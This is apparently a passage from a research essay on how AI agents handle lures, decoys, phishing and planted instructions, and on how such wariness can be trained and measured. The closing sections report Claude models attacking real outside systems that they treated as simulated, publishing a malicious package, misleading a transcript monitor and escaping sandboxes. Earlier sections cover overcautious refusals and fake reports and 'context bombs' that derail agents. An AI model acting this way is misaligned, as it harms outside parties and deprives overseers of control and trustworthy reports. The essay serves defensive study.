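A model that raises no false alarms in a test may still raise some in use. Suppose the new wording made a model flag 1% of genuine emails. It would have a 37% chance of flagging none in a set of 100 of them. In an inbox where 10 of every 1,000 emails are lures, the same 1% rate would produce about one false alarm for every lure.

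Heiding and colleagues also asked the models only to judge emails, but an agent working on another task may never judge them unless asked. The models that Zhu and colleagues used to screen false documents recognised them when asked, but often missed them while writing a report. A developer could get around this by having a second model judge each email before the agent acts on it.

Other prompts have helped less. Telling agents that their payments were real barely changed how they behaved on scam shopping sites, and a prompt that laid out a systematic method hardly helped agents facing traps in hacking puzzles. The tests differ too much for a firm comparison, but a specific question about the item at hand looks more useful than a general reminder to take care.

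### Warning agents about decoys

Tracebit, which sells decoys, tested a general warning about possible deception on AI agents that were attacking a company's simulated cloud account. The study covered ten models and 951 attack runs (Brucato, 2026, *Webinar*). According to Cox (2026), in *Context bombs*, agents did the worst kinds of damage significantly less often after the warning. hrbrmstr mentions a big drop for Claude Opus 4.7 and calls the study a replication of Tularosa, the experiment in which a warning about deception led human red-teamers to attack fewer real computers when decoys were present.

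Cox points out that defenders can't use this, because attackers write their own agents' prompts. But the result should worry companies that write the prompts for agents they deploy. The warned agents achieved less of what they had set out to do, and an honest agent that reacted the same way would get less of its employer's work done.

A drop in success could also mean that the agents avoided real targets as well as decoys, or spent their time looking for traps, without getting better at recognising decoys.

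An agent can do much worse if it trusts a false warning. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes a later experiment in which researchers planted a fake security report that called real targets decoys. Four of the models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only 2 of 40 with it. Some of the models accepted the report's warnings and stopped early, although the real targets were still open to attack.

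Tracebit left refusals and technical failures out of these counts, so they don't explain the drop. The company has a stake in the outcome, since it has described AI attackers as an existential threat to its business. But its method is reasonable, because Tracebit compares each technique with a control that has the same model, provider, prompt and time limit, and runs each technique about ten times on every model.

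The fake report fooled attackers, but the same trick would work on an honest agent. Someone who wanted the nightly backup to stay broken could leave a note saying that the backup's password is a honeytoken. An agent that had learned to avoid anything labeled a trap would leave the password alone and give up. It would do better to ask the security team, who would know which honeytokens they had planted.

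### Why Honeyquest seems to disagree

*Hacking the Hackers* reports Honeyquest results in which models usually attacked the traps they suspected. This suggests that suspicion barely affects what models do, but Tracebit's study suggests that it affects their behavior a great deal.

The two studies may not conflict, because Honeyquest counts traps taken, while Tracebit's result is about how fully the agents took over the account. An agent could touch every decoy it came across and still run out of time before gaining control. The warned red-teamers in the Tularosa experiment behaved somewhat like this, reaching a decoy sooner than the others but getting less far.

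The two studies also differed in the source of the suspicion. In Honeyquest, the models became suspicious on their own, and may have had no instructions about how to act on their suspicion. In Tracebit's study, whoever set the task warned the models, and a model could reasonably read the warning as a request to be careful.

Carelessness could also have worse consequences in Tracebit's tests. Honeyquest's models answered in a single turn, without tools, and nothing happened if they marked a trap. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes a follow-up to the warning study in which agents worked through an account with about 300 resources. Their prompt told them to be stealthy where possible, which gives an agent a reason to avoid decoys it suspects. If the warned agents had a similar prompt, the warning may have worked only because they had already been told to be stealthy.

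According to hrbrmstr, the Honeyquest researchers noted the conflict and listed the environment, the prompting and the kind of deception as possible causes. Nobody yet knows how much each contributed. An easy first test would be to give the Honeyquest models the same warning, since that would change only the prompting.

Giving an agent specialist knowledge about decoys is different from warning it about them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites an attacking agent that correctly identified decoys in 97% of cases when its prompt contained such knowledge, compared with 19% without it. The gain is large, but these figures alone don't rule out that the agent also mistook more real systems for decoys.

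### Turning experts' experience into cases

Experts' knowledge is worth collecting because much of it isn't written down. Some of the signs of infection that Crandall collected from neonatal nurses had not yet appeared in the medical literature, so a model trained on that literature couldn't have learned them from it. Kahneman and Klein report that the course Crandall and a colleague built from the signs spread widely among nurses.

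Developers could turn critical decision interviews into cases for agents in much the same way. Suppose an accountant describes nearly paying a fake invoice. A case writer stops the story at each point where the accountant made a judgment and gives the agent only what the accountant had then, such as the invoice, the supplier's earlier emails and the payment records. The agent's options include what the accountant did next and what the accountant told the interviewer a less experienced colleague might have done.

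ShadowBox is a method for training people with cases like these. Neil Hintze, a New York firefighter, devised it, and Klein and his colleagues developed it further. Trainees read a scenario that stops at several points. At each stop they rank a few options, such as what to do next or what information to look for, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why. The experts don't have to be present, so a few can teach many people. In trials with American soldiers and marines, trainees' rankings moved closer to the experts' after a short course.

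The method would suit agents because it tests actions. Many models already mention traps readily, so teaching them to spot traps may add little. An agent with the failing backup would have to rank four options: testing the backup with its own password, asking the person who set the task, reading the unexplained password file, and trying one of the logins inside it. An agent that writes "this may be a trap" but ranks trying a login first has got the case wrong.

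Each case also needs a matching version in which the same action is legitimate. Here, the person who set the task has named the password file and said which login the backup uses, so the agent should use that login. An agent that has only learned to avoid password files will fail this version. Interviewers would have to ask for such cases deliberately, because people remember the fraud they caught better than the strange invoice that turned out to be fine.

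Because ShadowBox teaches agreement with experts, it would pass on their mistakes, such as Riley's about the radar blip, as efficiently as their skill. A panel of red-teamers like those in the Tularosa experiment could have taught very little about recognising decoys. Case writers should therefore check experts' cues against records of what happened, as tests eventually checked the nurses' cues.

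Cases can go into an agent's prompt or its training. A prompt is easier to correct when fraudsters change their methods, but it has room for only a few cases. These may help only with lures that closely resemble them, much as practice targets did for people.

### Training on lures and lookalikes

Reinforcement learning could teach the skill more thoroughly. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. To teach calibrated wariness, developers would mix lures with legitimate items that look like them, and take off points both for acting on a lure and for refusing a legitimate item. If they penalised only the first error, the model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

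Good lookalikes take work to make. AWS's *The state of AI for security* introduces a set of 14,822 code samples in 16 programming languages, with both real security flaws and safe code that looks risky. AWS built the set to test models, and nobody planted the flaws as traps, but it shows that developers can produce lookalikes in large numbers.

Developers must also decide how often lures should appear in training. Realistic training would contain very few, so the model would get little practice. If developers add many more without changing the penalties, the model learns to be far too suspicious.

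The example of 1,000 items with 10 lures shows how large this effect can be. In deployment, trusting a lure does 200 units of harm, rejecting a genuine item does 1, and d′ is 2. Suppose half of the training items are lures, and the model learns the threshold that earns the most points. It loses 1 point in training each time it rejects a genuine item. The table shows the results when the model is then deployed with no way to check items.

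| Lures in training | Points lost for trusting a lure | Genuine items refused at work | Lures trusted at work | Total cost at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 256 | 0.9 | 432 |
| 50% | 200 | 941 | 0 | 941 |
| 50% | 2 | 254 | 0.9 | 432 |
| 50% | 1 | 157 | 1.6 | 474 |

In the second row, the developers have used the true harm as the penalty, which seems the obvious choice. The resulting agent refuses 95% of its genuine work. The penalty has to shrink as lures become more common in training. If p is the share of lures at work and q the share in training, the right figure is

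training penalty = real penalty × [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − q)/q]

Here that gives 200 × 1/99 × 1, or about 2. The model then gets plenty of practice and still learns the best threshold for its job.

Real training won't follow the formula exactly, and the share of lures an agent meets at work changes. Developers could vary that share between training tasks and give the model relevant information each time, such as a warning that fraudsters have been targeting the company this month. A model that learned to use this information would adjust its threshold to the circumstances, as calibrated wariness requires.

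The scoring should also account for checks. If looking up an account number loses the model 0.2 points and wrongly refusing an invoice loses it 1, it has a reason to look things up. It should earn nothing for voicing suspicion, because otherwise it can collect points by mentioning traps everywhere without changing what it does.

### When training makes agents too cautious

Developers already train models to resist prompt injection. Pasquini and colleagues write that agents are getting better at detecting and rejecting planted instructions. Results on AgentDojo are consistent with that, since unrelated orders succeeded at most 2.2% of the time against six recent models. But this training covers only part of the problem, because an agent that ignores planted orders can still believe a planted document.

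It may also make agents give up too easily. That could be why attacks reduced task completion more for Claude Haiku 4.5 than for GPT-4o mini, which was less resistant, though this comparison isn't enough to establish it.

Safety training, which teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, provides stronger evidence. Tracebit defines a "context bomb" as a short text, hidden in a decoy, that triggers a model's safety refusals. In its July test of five models and 152 attack runs, planting one in a decoy secret cut the share of runs in which agents gained full control of the account from 57% to 5%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share fell from 93% to zero. The text was unrelated to the agent's task but touched on a subject that makes the model, or the company serving it, end the conversation.

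Text that stops an attacking agent could stop an honest one just as abruptly. Tracebit notes that malicious software has already carried text designed to provoke refusals from AI tools that inspect it. A security agent that refuses to keep reading fails at its job because of its own caution.

Tracebit suggests that honest agents are less likely to run into a context bomb, since an agent fixing a fault tends to read one particular secret while an attacker reads them all. That is probably true of a quick repair, but a thorough agent that searches every secret for the cause of a failure would behave much more like the attacker.

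When a model refuses for safety reasons, it is reacting to a subject and may not suspect anyone of planting it, so a refusal isn't the same as wariness. Refusals still show the risk of training a model to respond drastically to a cue that anyone can copy. If developers train agents to drop a task at the first sign of a lure, an opponent can make them drop it by planting that sign.

More capable models may be harder to deceive, as Tracebit found in its October tests. When it used nine deception techniques together, four of the seven models never reached an objective, while OpenAI's Astra reached at least one in 8 of 10 runs. But Astra took an average of 81 minutes per run, up from 9, and completed an average of 1.1 objectives, down from 2.4. It seems to have recovered from the lures more than it avoided them.

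Tracebit, which admits it is biased, argues that it will be very difficult to train a model that attacks well and doesn't fall for deception, because finding a real way in requires exploring and following promising leads. This is convincing as a reason for an agent to open files, since it can't find anything otherwise, but less convincing as a reason to act on what they contain, because an agent can read a password file without using the passwords.

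### Separating examining from using

An employer can build that distinction into the work, so that less depends on the agent's judgment. The model that reads the untrusted material has no passwords, internet connection or power to change anything. It fills in a fixed form, which for an invoice might contain the supplier's name, the amount and the account number. A payment can go out only after a separate program compares the account number with the company's own records.

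Examining something is itself risky for an agent that can act. The AI Now Institute warns that when an agent checks outside code for security problems, an attacker can put instructions in the code that get the agent to run malicious software on the user's computer. A model that can only read the code and fill in a form can still fall for the instructions, but it can do little more than fill in the form wrongly.

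The form protects well against planted orders but much less well against false information, since a fraudster's account number fits in the same box as a real one. Comparing the number with the company's records catches it, because the fraudster doesn't control those records.

Removing an opportunity can also work better than teaching an agent to resist it. In a controlled part of *Optional Traps*, an attacking agent stole records in all 20 sessions in which a web page leaked a real key. It stole none in the 20 sessions with the page closed or the 20 with a planted key on the page. Closing the leak was enough to prevent the thefts, and the planted key added only an alarm and a way to block the intruder. Similarly, if the payroll system accepts no connections from the agent repairing the backup, the agent can do little with a payroll login it finds in the wrong folder.

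### Checking before irreversible steps

Deleting data, sending money, installing software and giving out a password deserve a check every time, however safe they look, because they are hard or impossible to undo. At PocketOS, a rule that no agent could delete storage without a second confirmation would have left time to notice that the storage held the live database.

The check has to test the right thing. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* describes a scan of 6,214 websites belonging to defence contractors and other large companies. Many published files for AI agents to read. On 120 sites, such a file pointed to software packages or web domains that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a few of the names and uploaded packages that would contact their server when run. The first response arrived within an hour.

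An agent that checked only whether the package existed would have approved it, since the researchers had just created it. An agent that checked whether a reputable company recommended it would have approved it too. Either agent would have done better to look up who published the package and when, or to install only from a list its employer had already approved.

Asking a person to approve each step is a weaker safeguard than it appears. In Li and colleagues' experiment, only a quarter of the participants noticed that their agent was under attack, even with alerts that interrupted them. An approval request is more useful if it includes a fact the person can judge at a glance, such as "this account number differs from the one we paid last month".

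### Reporting a doubt and carrying on

An agent that suspects one item can set it aside and finish the rest of the task. Suppose it has 20 genuine invoices to pay and wrongly suspects 5% of genuine invoices. If it stops the whole job whenever it suspects one, it will finish only about 36% of such batches. If it sets aside only the doubtful ones, it will pay 19 of the 20 on average, and someone can check the rest later.

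This also gives an opponent less power, because a planted email that would have stopped the whole batch now holds up only one payment. *Optional Traps* applied the same principle on the defenders' side. When an alarm went off in one of its tests, the system blocked only the client that triggered it, and a legitimate client went on to complete all 100 of its requests.

An agent can't always carry on with the rest of the job. If it doubts the only password that can run the backup, it has nothing else to work on and has to ask. It should also stop if the doubtful item may already have affected the rest of its work, for instance if it has installed a package it now distrusts.

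The agent's report should be short and specific, such as "Invoice 14 has a new account number, and I have not paid it." The employer would not know what to check after a general remark about possible fraud. After checking, the employer should record whether the invoice was fake or genuine. Employees seldom find out whether their suspicions were right, but an agent can be trained on its recorded suspicions and their outcomes, including the false alarms.

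## How can calibrated wariness be measured?

Measuring calibrated wariness requires a test that includes both lures and legitimate items that look like lures, and that scores the agent separately on each. An employer's record of an agent's suspicions isn't enough, because it leaves out any undiscovered lures that the agent trusted. In a test, the people who planted the lures know where they all are.

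### Building the test

The first step is to choose real work, such as paying a company's invoices, and to keep only the tasks that the agent can complete when nobody has planted anything. The tasks should also be new, so that they can't have appeared in the model's training data, and should require the agent to find its own evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a test in which agents have to search the surrounding records for evidence to decide whether to dismiss or escalate a security alert. An earlier test supplied the evidence.

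The next step is to copy each task and add one lure to the copy, changing nothing else. The software behind *AgentLSD* makes sure that a fake address can't overlap with one the agent needs for the real solution. It also opens the page in a browser to confirm that the lure appears. Without the browser check, an agent could get credit for avoiding a lure it never received.

The test also needs legitimate items that look suspicious. Real suppliers sometimes change banks, so some genuine invoices should have new account numbers, along with evidence the agent could use to confirm the change. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) shows how to do this systematically, using four versions of each task in which the action looks either risky or routine and is either permitted or forbidden. If an agent completes the permitted task when it looks routine but not when it looks risky, it probably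 refused because of how the task looked, not because the work was too hard.

A realistic base rate is harder to arrange. If 1% of invoices are lures, a test with 100 lures needs 9,900 genuine invoices, and running an agent on all of them may cost too much. Designers can instead use a smaller, balanced set to measure H, the share of lures that the agent flags, and F, the share of legitimate items that it flags. They can then work out how often a flag would be right at any base rate p:

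share of flags that are right = pH/[pH + (1 − p)F]

This assumes that the agent flags items the same way no matter how rare lures are. People flag differently when lures are rare, so a smaller part of the test is worth running at the real rate to see whether the agent does too.

Nobody knows exactly what share of real interactions are attacks, and *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting results for a range of plausible rates. In its example, a defence stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of legitimate interactions. If 1% of interactions are attacks, 47.6% of the defence's interventions stop an attack. The same calculation gives only about 8% if the attack rate is 0.1%.

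The designers then set a penalty for each mistake, both touching a lure and refusing a legitimate item, and tell the agent what the penalties are. *Honeyquest* didn't penalize the models for touching a trap, which made their answers hard to interpret. The penalty can also depend on how far the agent goes. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) separately counts how often an agent reaches an attacker's page, how often it tries to interact with that page, and how often the attack succeeds. An invoice test could deduct a few points for opening a suspicious link and many more for sending money.

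Finally, people who do the job should work through the same items, with the same information and penalties. If no expert can tell a lure from its genuine twin, the item may be unfair, or the sensible response may be to ask someone. But the score should depend on whether each item is actually a lure, not on what most experts thought.

### What to record

An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so each needs its own column in the results.

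| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Suspicion stated | Whether the agent gives a specific reason to distrust the item |
| Suspicion acted on | Whether it then checks the item, sets it aside or refuses it |
| False alarms | How often it refuses legitimate items |
| Task completion | Whether it finishes the rest of the work correctly |
| Effort | Steps, tokens and time, compared with the clean task |
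| Recovery after contact | How soon it leaves a lure it has touched, and whether it still finishes |
| Stated probabilities | How well its estimates match the outcomes |

An agent's actions should be measured from logs, because its own account may be wrong. Ahmed and colleagues compare what the agent typed into each page with the private data it was holding. They count a run as a leak if the agent gives a password to a phishing page, even if it then signs in at the genuine site.

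Researchers can measure the recognition–action gap by giving an agent the same items twice, once as part of a task and once with a direct question. Wu and colleagues did this with their rebuilt scam websites. When asked directly whether a site was legitimate or a scam, the six models recognised between 88 and 100% of the scams. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98%, but it had taken the final step on 35% of scam tasks when carrying out a user's request.

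This is better evidence of a gap than the Honeyquest results, because the models weren't just suspicious of everything. They called at most 9% of the genuine sites scams. But the question itself raises the possibility of a scam, so the answers show what a model can recognise when prompted, not what it noticed during the task.

The wording of such a question can distort the answer. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models whether using a tool was a wise choice, and then whether it was a mistake. Most were reluctant to act under either wording, but four had seemed reluctant mainly because they tended to answer "No". Anyone testing wariness should therefore ask both whether an item is a lure and whether it is legitimate.

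### Comparing two agents

Suppose two agents each judge 100 lures and 100 legitimate items. The standard formula for discrimination, which Dong and colleagues also use, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For Agent A below, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.40) is −0.25, which gives a d′ of 1.53.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
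|---|---|---|
| Lures flagged | 90 of 100 | 75 of 100 |
| Legitimate items flagged | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.96 |
| Share of flags that are right in the test | 69% | 88% |
| Share of flags that are right at a 1% base rate | 2% | 7% |

A would rank first on a test with only lures. B catches fewer lures but is the better judge, and at a realistic base rate its flags are about three times as likely to be right. Even so, 93% of B's flags at that rate are false alarms.

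A can still be the better choice if misses are harmful enough. In 1,000 items with 10 lures, A misses one lure and flags 396 legitimate items, while B misses 2.5 lures on average and flags 99 legitimate items. A therefore has 1.5 fewer misses but 297 more false alarms, so it does less total harm if a miss is more than 198 times as harmful as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 200, the totals are 596 for A and 599 for B. If a miss counts as 1,000, they are 1,396 for A and 2,599 for B.

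But B would do better still if its developers could lower its threshold. With its d′ of 1.96, it could flag 90 of the lures and only 25 of the legitimate items, which would bring its total to about 1,248, less than A's. There is some evidence that developers can do this. Dong and colleagues retrained four models and shifted their threshold for using a tool without significantly changing their discrimination. A is the better choice only if a miss is very costly and the company can't adjust either agent.

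A single overall score can hide these differences. On a test of when to use a tool, Dong and colleagues found that gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64), though gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool and Phi-3.5-mini used it most of the time. *TACT-Bench* (2026) multiplies an agent's resistance to threats by its competence at legitimate requests. An agent that refuses everything therefore scores zero, as it should, but an agent with 90% resistance and 50% competence scores the same as one with 50% resistance and 90% competence.

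Reporting d′ and the threshold separately makes clearer what has changed. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) tested whether models give in to users who disagree with them. When users appealed to authority, GPT-6 Luna Pro gave in to 56% of those who were right and 5% of those who were wrong. When users kept insisting, it gave in to 83% and 21% respectively. Its d′ was 1.72 both times, so insistence made the model more likely to give in but didn't change how well it distinguished users who were right from those who were wrong.

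### Do stated probabilities match outcomes?

The Brier score measures how far an agent's stated probabilities are from what turned out to be true. Each lure counts as 1 and each legitimate item as 0, and the score is the average squared difference between these values and the agent's probabilities. Suppose an agent gives three invoices a 90%, 20% and 60% chance of being lures, and only the first is a lure. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.36, so the score is 0.41/3, or about 0.14. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

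When lures are rare, an agent can get a very good score without distinguishing lures from other items. If 1% of items are lures and the agent always answers 1%, its score is about 0.01. Designers should therefore compare each agent's score with the score for that constant answer. They should also group the items by the probability the agent gave. About a fifth of the items it rated at 20% should be lures.

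If lures are more common in the test than in real work, the designers should tell the agent how common they are in the test. Otherwise its estimates may look too low when they would be about right for the job.

### How many trials are enough?

An agent that avoids 100 lures in a row could still fail about 3% of the time. If its true failure rate were 3%, it would have a 4.8% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 independent trials without a failure, so by the usual 95% standard, the result only rules out rates above about 3%. After n trials without a failure, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, so ruling out a failure rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

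Many published tests are much smaller. *Optional Traps* reports no thefts in 20 sessions after the defenders closed a leak, and gives an upper limit of 16.1% for the theft rate. Small samples also leave false alarm rates uncertain. Four of the models Wu and colleagues tested completed every task on the 53 genuine websites, but each could still fail on around 5% of genuine sites.

Repeating a test item gives less information than adding a new one. *AgentShield* (2026), which describes a system for detecting compromised agents, ran 97 ordinary tasks five times each to look for false alarms. If none of those 485 runs had produced one, the approximation would give an upper limit of 0.6% on the false-alarm rate. But if each task always comes out the same way, there are only 97 independent trials, and the limit is about 3%.

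Comparing two agents takes even more trials. With 100 lures and 100 legitimate items for each agent, the difference in d′ between A and B is 0.42, with a margin of error of about ±0.60, so B's lead could easily be due to chance. The test would need about 400 items of each kind to have a good chance of confirming a difference that size.

### How tests can mislead

Tests make detectors look better than they are when the legitimate items are too easy. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied programs that look for signs of an attack in the record of an agent's actions. One flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of legitimate sessions that resembled attacks. At an attack rate of 2%, 11.7% of its flags would be correct if all the legitimate sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if they all resembled attacks.

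Lookalikes are a useful test only if they share the cue that the judge relies on. Abbasi and colleagues took theirs from *AgentDrift* (2026), which tested them on its own simple detector. That detector relied partly on whether a message went outside the company, and few of the lookalikes did. It flagged 11.6% of them, hardly more than the 10.5% it flagged among ordinary records, so they were easy for this detector even though they were difficult for the one Abbasi and colleagues tested.

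Tests also commonly contain far too many lures. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal records, the attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86%, and none of the evaluations varied that share. When the share is realistic, reporting only accuracy can mislead. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) used a public collection of attempted attacks on an email assistant. Fewer than 1% of them fully succeeded, so a detector of successful attacks would be more than 99% accurate even if it never raised an alarm.

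The prompt can matter more than the model. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on phishing emails with different system prompts. The model let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt put security first, and 97% when it stressed efficiency. A company should therefore test an agent with the prompt the agent will use at work. A test whose prompt rewards every mark, as Honeyquest's may have done, mostly measures how the model responds to that reward. What a model writes about its suspicion is also poor evidence of what it will do, so the score should depend on its actions.

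Agents can also look careful because they are incompetent. In one *Optional Traps* test, attacking agents made 90 requests for protected records and got none, but every request went to an address that didn't exist. Tan and colleagues count a phishing email as detected if the agent reports, archives or ignores it, or unsubscribes. By this measure, an agent that ignored most of its email would seem very good at detecting phishing, and only its handling of genuine email would show otherwise. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) uses a language model to separate unnecessary refusals from justified ones when fixed rules can't.

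A model may also score high because its training data included the test's lures. Tan and colleagues' six agents perfectly handled the old phishing emails, which came from public collections and mostly dated from the 2000s. Those emails may have been in the models' training data, but nobody has shown that this explains the result, and the emails may just be easy. Abbasi and colleagues found a clearer shortcut in recorded runs from AgentDojo, the set of office-style tasks. Five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the ordinary runs, so a program could identify those attacks almost perfectly by searching for the phrases. Detectors trained on AgentDrift's records did no better than chance on AgentDojo's.

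Test designers should therefore write new lures and keep some of them private. Even then, an agent may be careful only because it suspects it is being tested.

### Which recent tests score false alarms?

Several tests from 2026 include both harmful and legitimate items, but they differ in how closely the two match.

| Test | Harmful items | Legitimate items | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 377 tasks on scam sites | 53 tasks on genuine sites | Few genuine sites |
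| Ahmed and colleagues | 384 phishing cases | 384 matched cases | Half the items are lures |
| Yang and colleagues | 2,000 forbidden tasks | 2,000 permitted tasks | Tests permission, not planted lures |
| Tan and colleagues | Phishing emails | About as many ordinary emails | Ignoring an email counts as detecting it |
| *AgentLSD* | 14 traps | The same tasks without traps | No suspicious-looking legitimate items |

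The figures for Ahmed and colleagues exclude their separate test of whether agents find a safe way to finish the task. All five tests have a far higher proportion of harmful items than most agents would meet at work, so their results need adjusting for the base rate.

The matched cases show which precautions help. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, GPT-5-mini leaked private information 50.5 percentage points less often when users worded the sign-in request cautiously rather than neutrally, but it also completed 46.9 points fewer of the genuine requests. Giving it the site's official address and telling it to compare that with the page's address worked much better, reducing leaks by 49.5 points and increasing completed requests by 23.4. In a test with only phishing pages, the two precautions would have looked about equally effective.

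Ahmed and colleagues also report results for each kind of lure. When users asked it to sign in, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked information on 9.4% of pages with a misspelled address but on 90.6% of pages with the right address and an unencrypted connection. The unencrypted pages accounted for more than a third of its leaks. An average over all the phishing pages would suggest a general weakness, but much of the problem was that the model checked the address and ignored the connection.

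Yang and colleagues' results show how far a model's threshold can move while its discrimination stays much the same. Qwen3.8-27B blocked 97.4% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine, but completed only 37.1% of the permitted tasks that looked risky. An "uncensored" version blocked 66.4% and completed 90.2%. If every incomplete permitted task counts as a false alarm, d′ is about 1.6 for the original and 1.7 for the uncensored model. These figures are rough because some of the incomplete tasks may have been too hard for the model.

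They also trained a smaller model to revise an agent's reasoning just before each action. With its help, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the permitted tasks that looked risky, up from 28.7%, and still blocked 99.5% of the forbidden tasks that looked routine. GPT-5.5 seems to have become better at telling permitted tasks from forbidden ones, but its safety score across all four versions of the tasks fell from 99.4% to 95.5%.

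Other tests check whether defences against prompt injection are excessive and treat harmless text as an attack. NotInject is a collection of harmless text containing words that often appear in attacks. *CAPTURE* (2025) builds on it by putting such words into harmless requests that fit a particular setting, like questions about films or shares.

Defences often fail this kind of test. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that adding a single trigger word to a harmless input raised refusals by 40 to 50%. Models trained against prompt injection also tended to refuse the second of two harmless tasks, in some cases up to 90% of the time, although they handled it correctly on its own. Their scores for rejecting attacks were high and did not reflect these refusals.

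*PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that training detectors on made-up lookalikes fixed false alarms on similar examples, but most of the false alarms on real security-related prompts from public collections remained. A test should therefore take at least some of its suspicious-looking but legitimate items from real work, such as genuine invoices that once worried a company's own accountants.

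## What happens when an agent suspects that it is being tested?

An agent that suspects a test may behave better than it would at work, or it may decide that nothing it does matters. Wariness can lead to either, because a wary agent asks whether somebody has arranged the situation. Suppose the agent repairing the backup decides that someone left the password file for it to find. That person could be an attacker, someone on the company's security team, or a researcher running a test. If the agent concludes that it was a researcher, it may leave the logins alone because it thinks someone is watching, then use the next ones it finds when it thinks nobody is. Or it may assume the logins are fake, try them, and open the real payroll system.

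Training an agent to look for staged situations could therefore make it more likely to treat a real situation as staged. The clearest evidence of the harm this mistake can do comes from models that had a simpler reason to make it. They had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the real internet.

### Real systems that the models called simulated

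In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. An outside company had built the exercises, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack.

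The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5. According to a document in the exercise, someone at the fictional target would install a software package that didn't exist yet. The model published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that examine new packages. One machine leaked its login details, which the model used to enter the company's live database.

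Early on, Mythos 5 wrote that PyPI seemed like the real internet. One step later it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, then decided it was fairly confident that this one was simulated. When the security companies' machines installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

The model could interpret the evidence correctly. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result from the incident in isolation, the copies classified 79% as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real only about 1% of the time.

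Mythos 5 doubted what it saw but never seriously doubted the premise of its task. The power plant operators made a similar mistake when they explained away one bad reading after another. The idea of a simulation is especially hard to give up because a perfect simulation would look exactly like the real thing. The feint in the naval exercise had the same weakness, since no evidence in the table counted against it.

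Anthropic then reran the model from chosen points in the incident with altered evidence. In reruns that started just before the model committed to the upload, stronger signs of a real system raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead with the upload about 45% of the time either way, which is another gap between recognition and action. An explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped the upload by that route, but in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated site to upload to instead.

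Mythos 5's explanations also misled an AI model that Anthropic uses to look for dangerous behaviour in transcripts. This monitor flagged only around 1% of actions when the transcripts included Mythos 5's reasoning, but about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and recognised that the company was real, but assumed the company had agreed to take part. In reruns, further evidence that the company was real made no difference, and the model still acted against it about two-thirds of the time. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to about 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

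Anthropic's first account of three of the incidents, in July, suggested that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By September the company thought this explanation too generous, because the models had tended to interpret the evidence in whatever way let them continue. A reminder to stay within the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. The belief that the targets were simulated may therefore have been partly an excuse to continue.

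These findings come from Anthropic's study of its own models, conducted partly through edited transcripts that other AI models graded. The evaluator METR is now investigating independently. Anthropic found no single cause in the models' training, so the incidents don't show that training models to be wary causes such mistakes.

### Tempting agents out of a sandbox

Anthropic now tests new Claude models for a related failure before it deploys them. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives agents routine work inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. The researchers deliberately weaken each sandbox and put something useful just outside it. A second sandbox surrounds the first and keeps the agent off the real internet, according to the Wired report quoted in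 Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026).

An agent can pass the Siren test by respecting its limits, even if it never suspects a trap, because the lures tempt more than they deceive. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from more than 1,700 scenarios. The newest models, Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 series, reached outside their sandbox in 21 to 32% of scenarios. The rate at which they then used what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed was only 0.6 to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Wired's report presents this second measure as the rate at which models "fell for the honeypot", which makes the newest models sound more restrained than they were.

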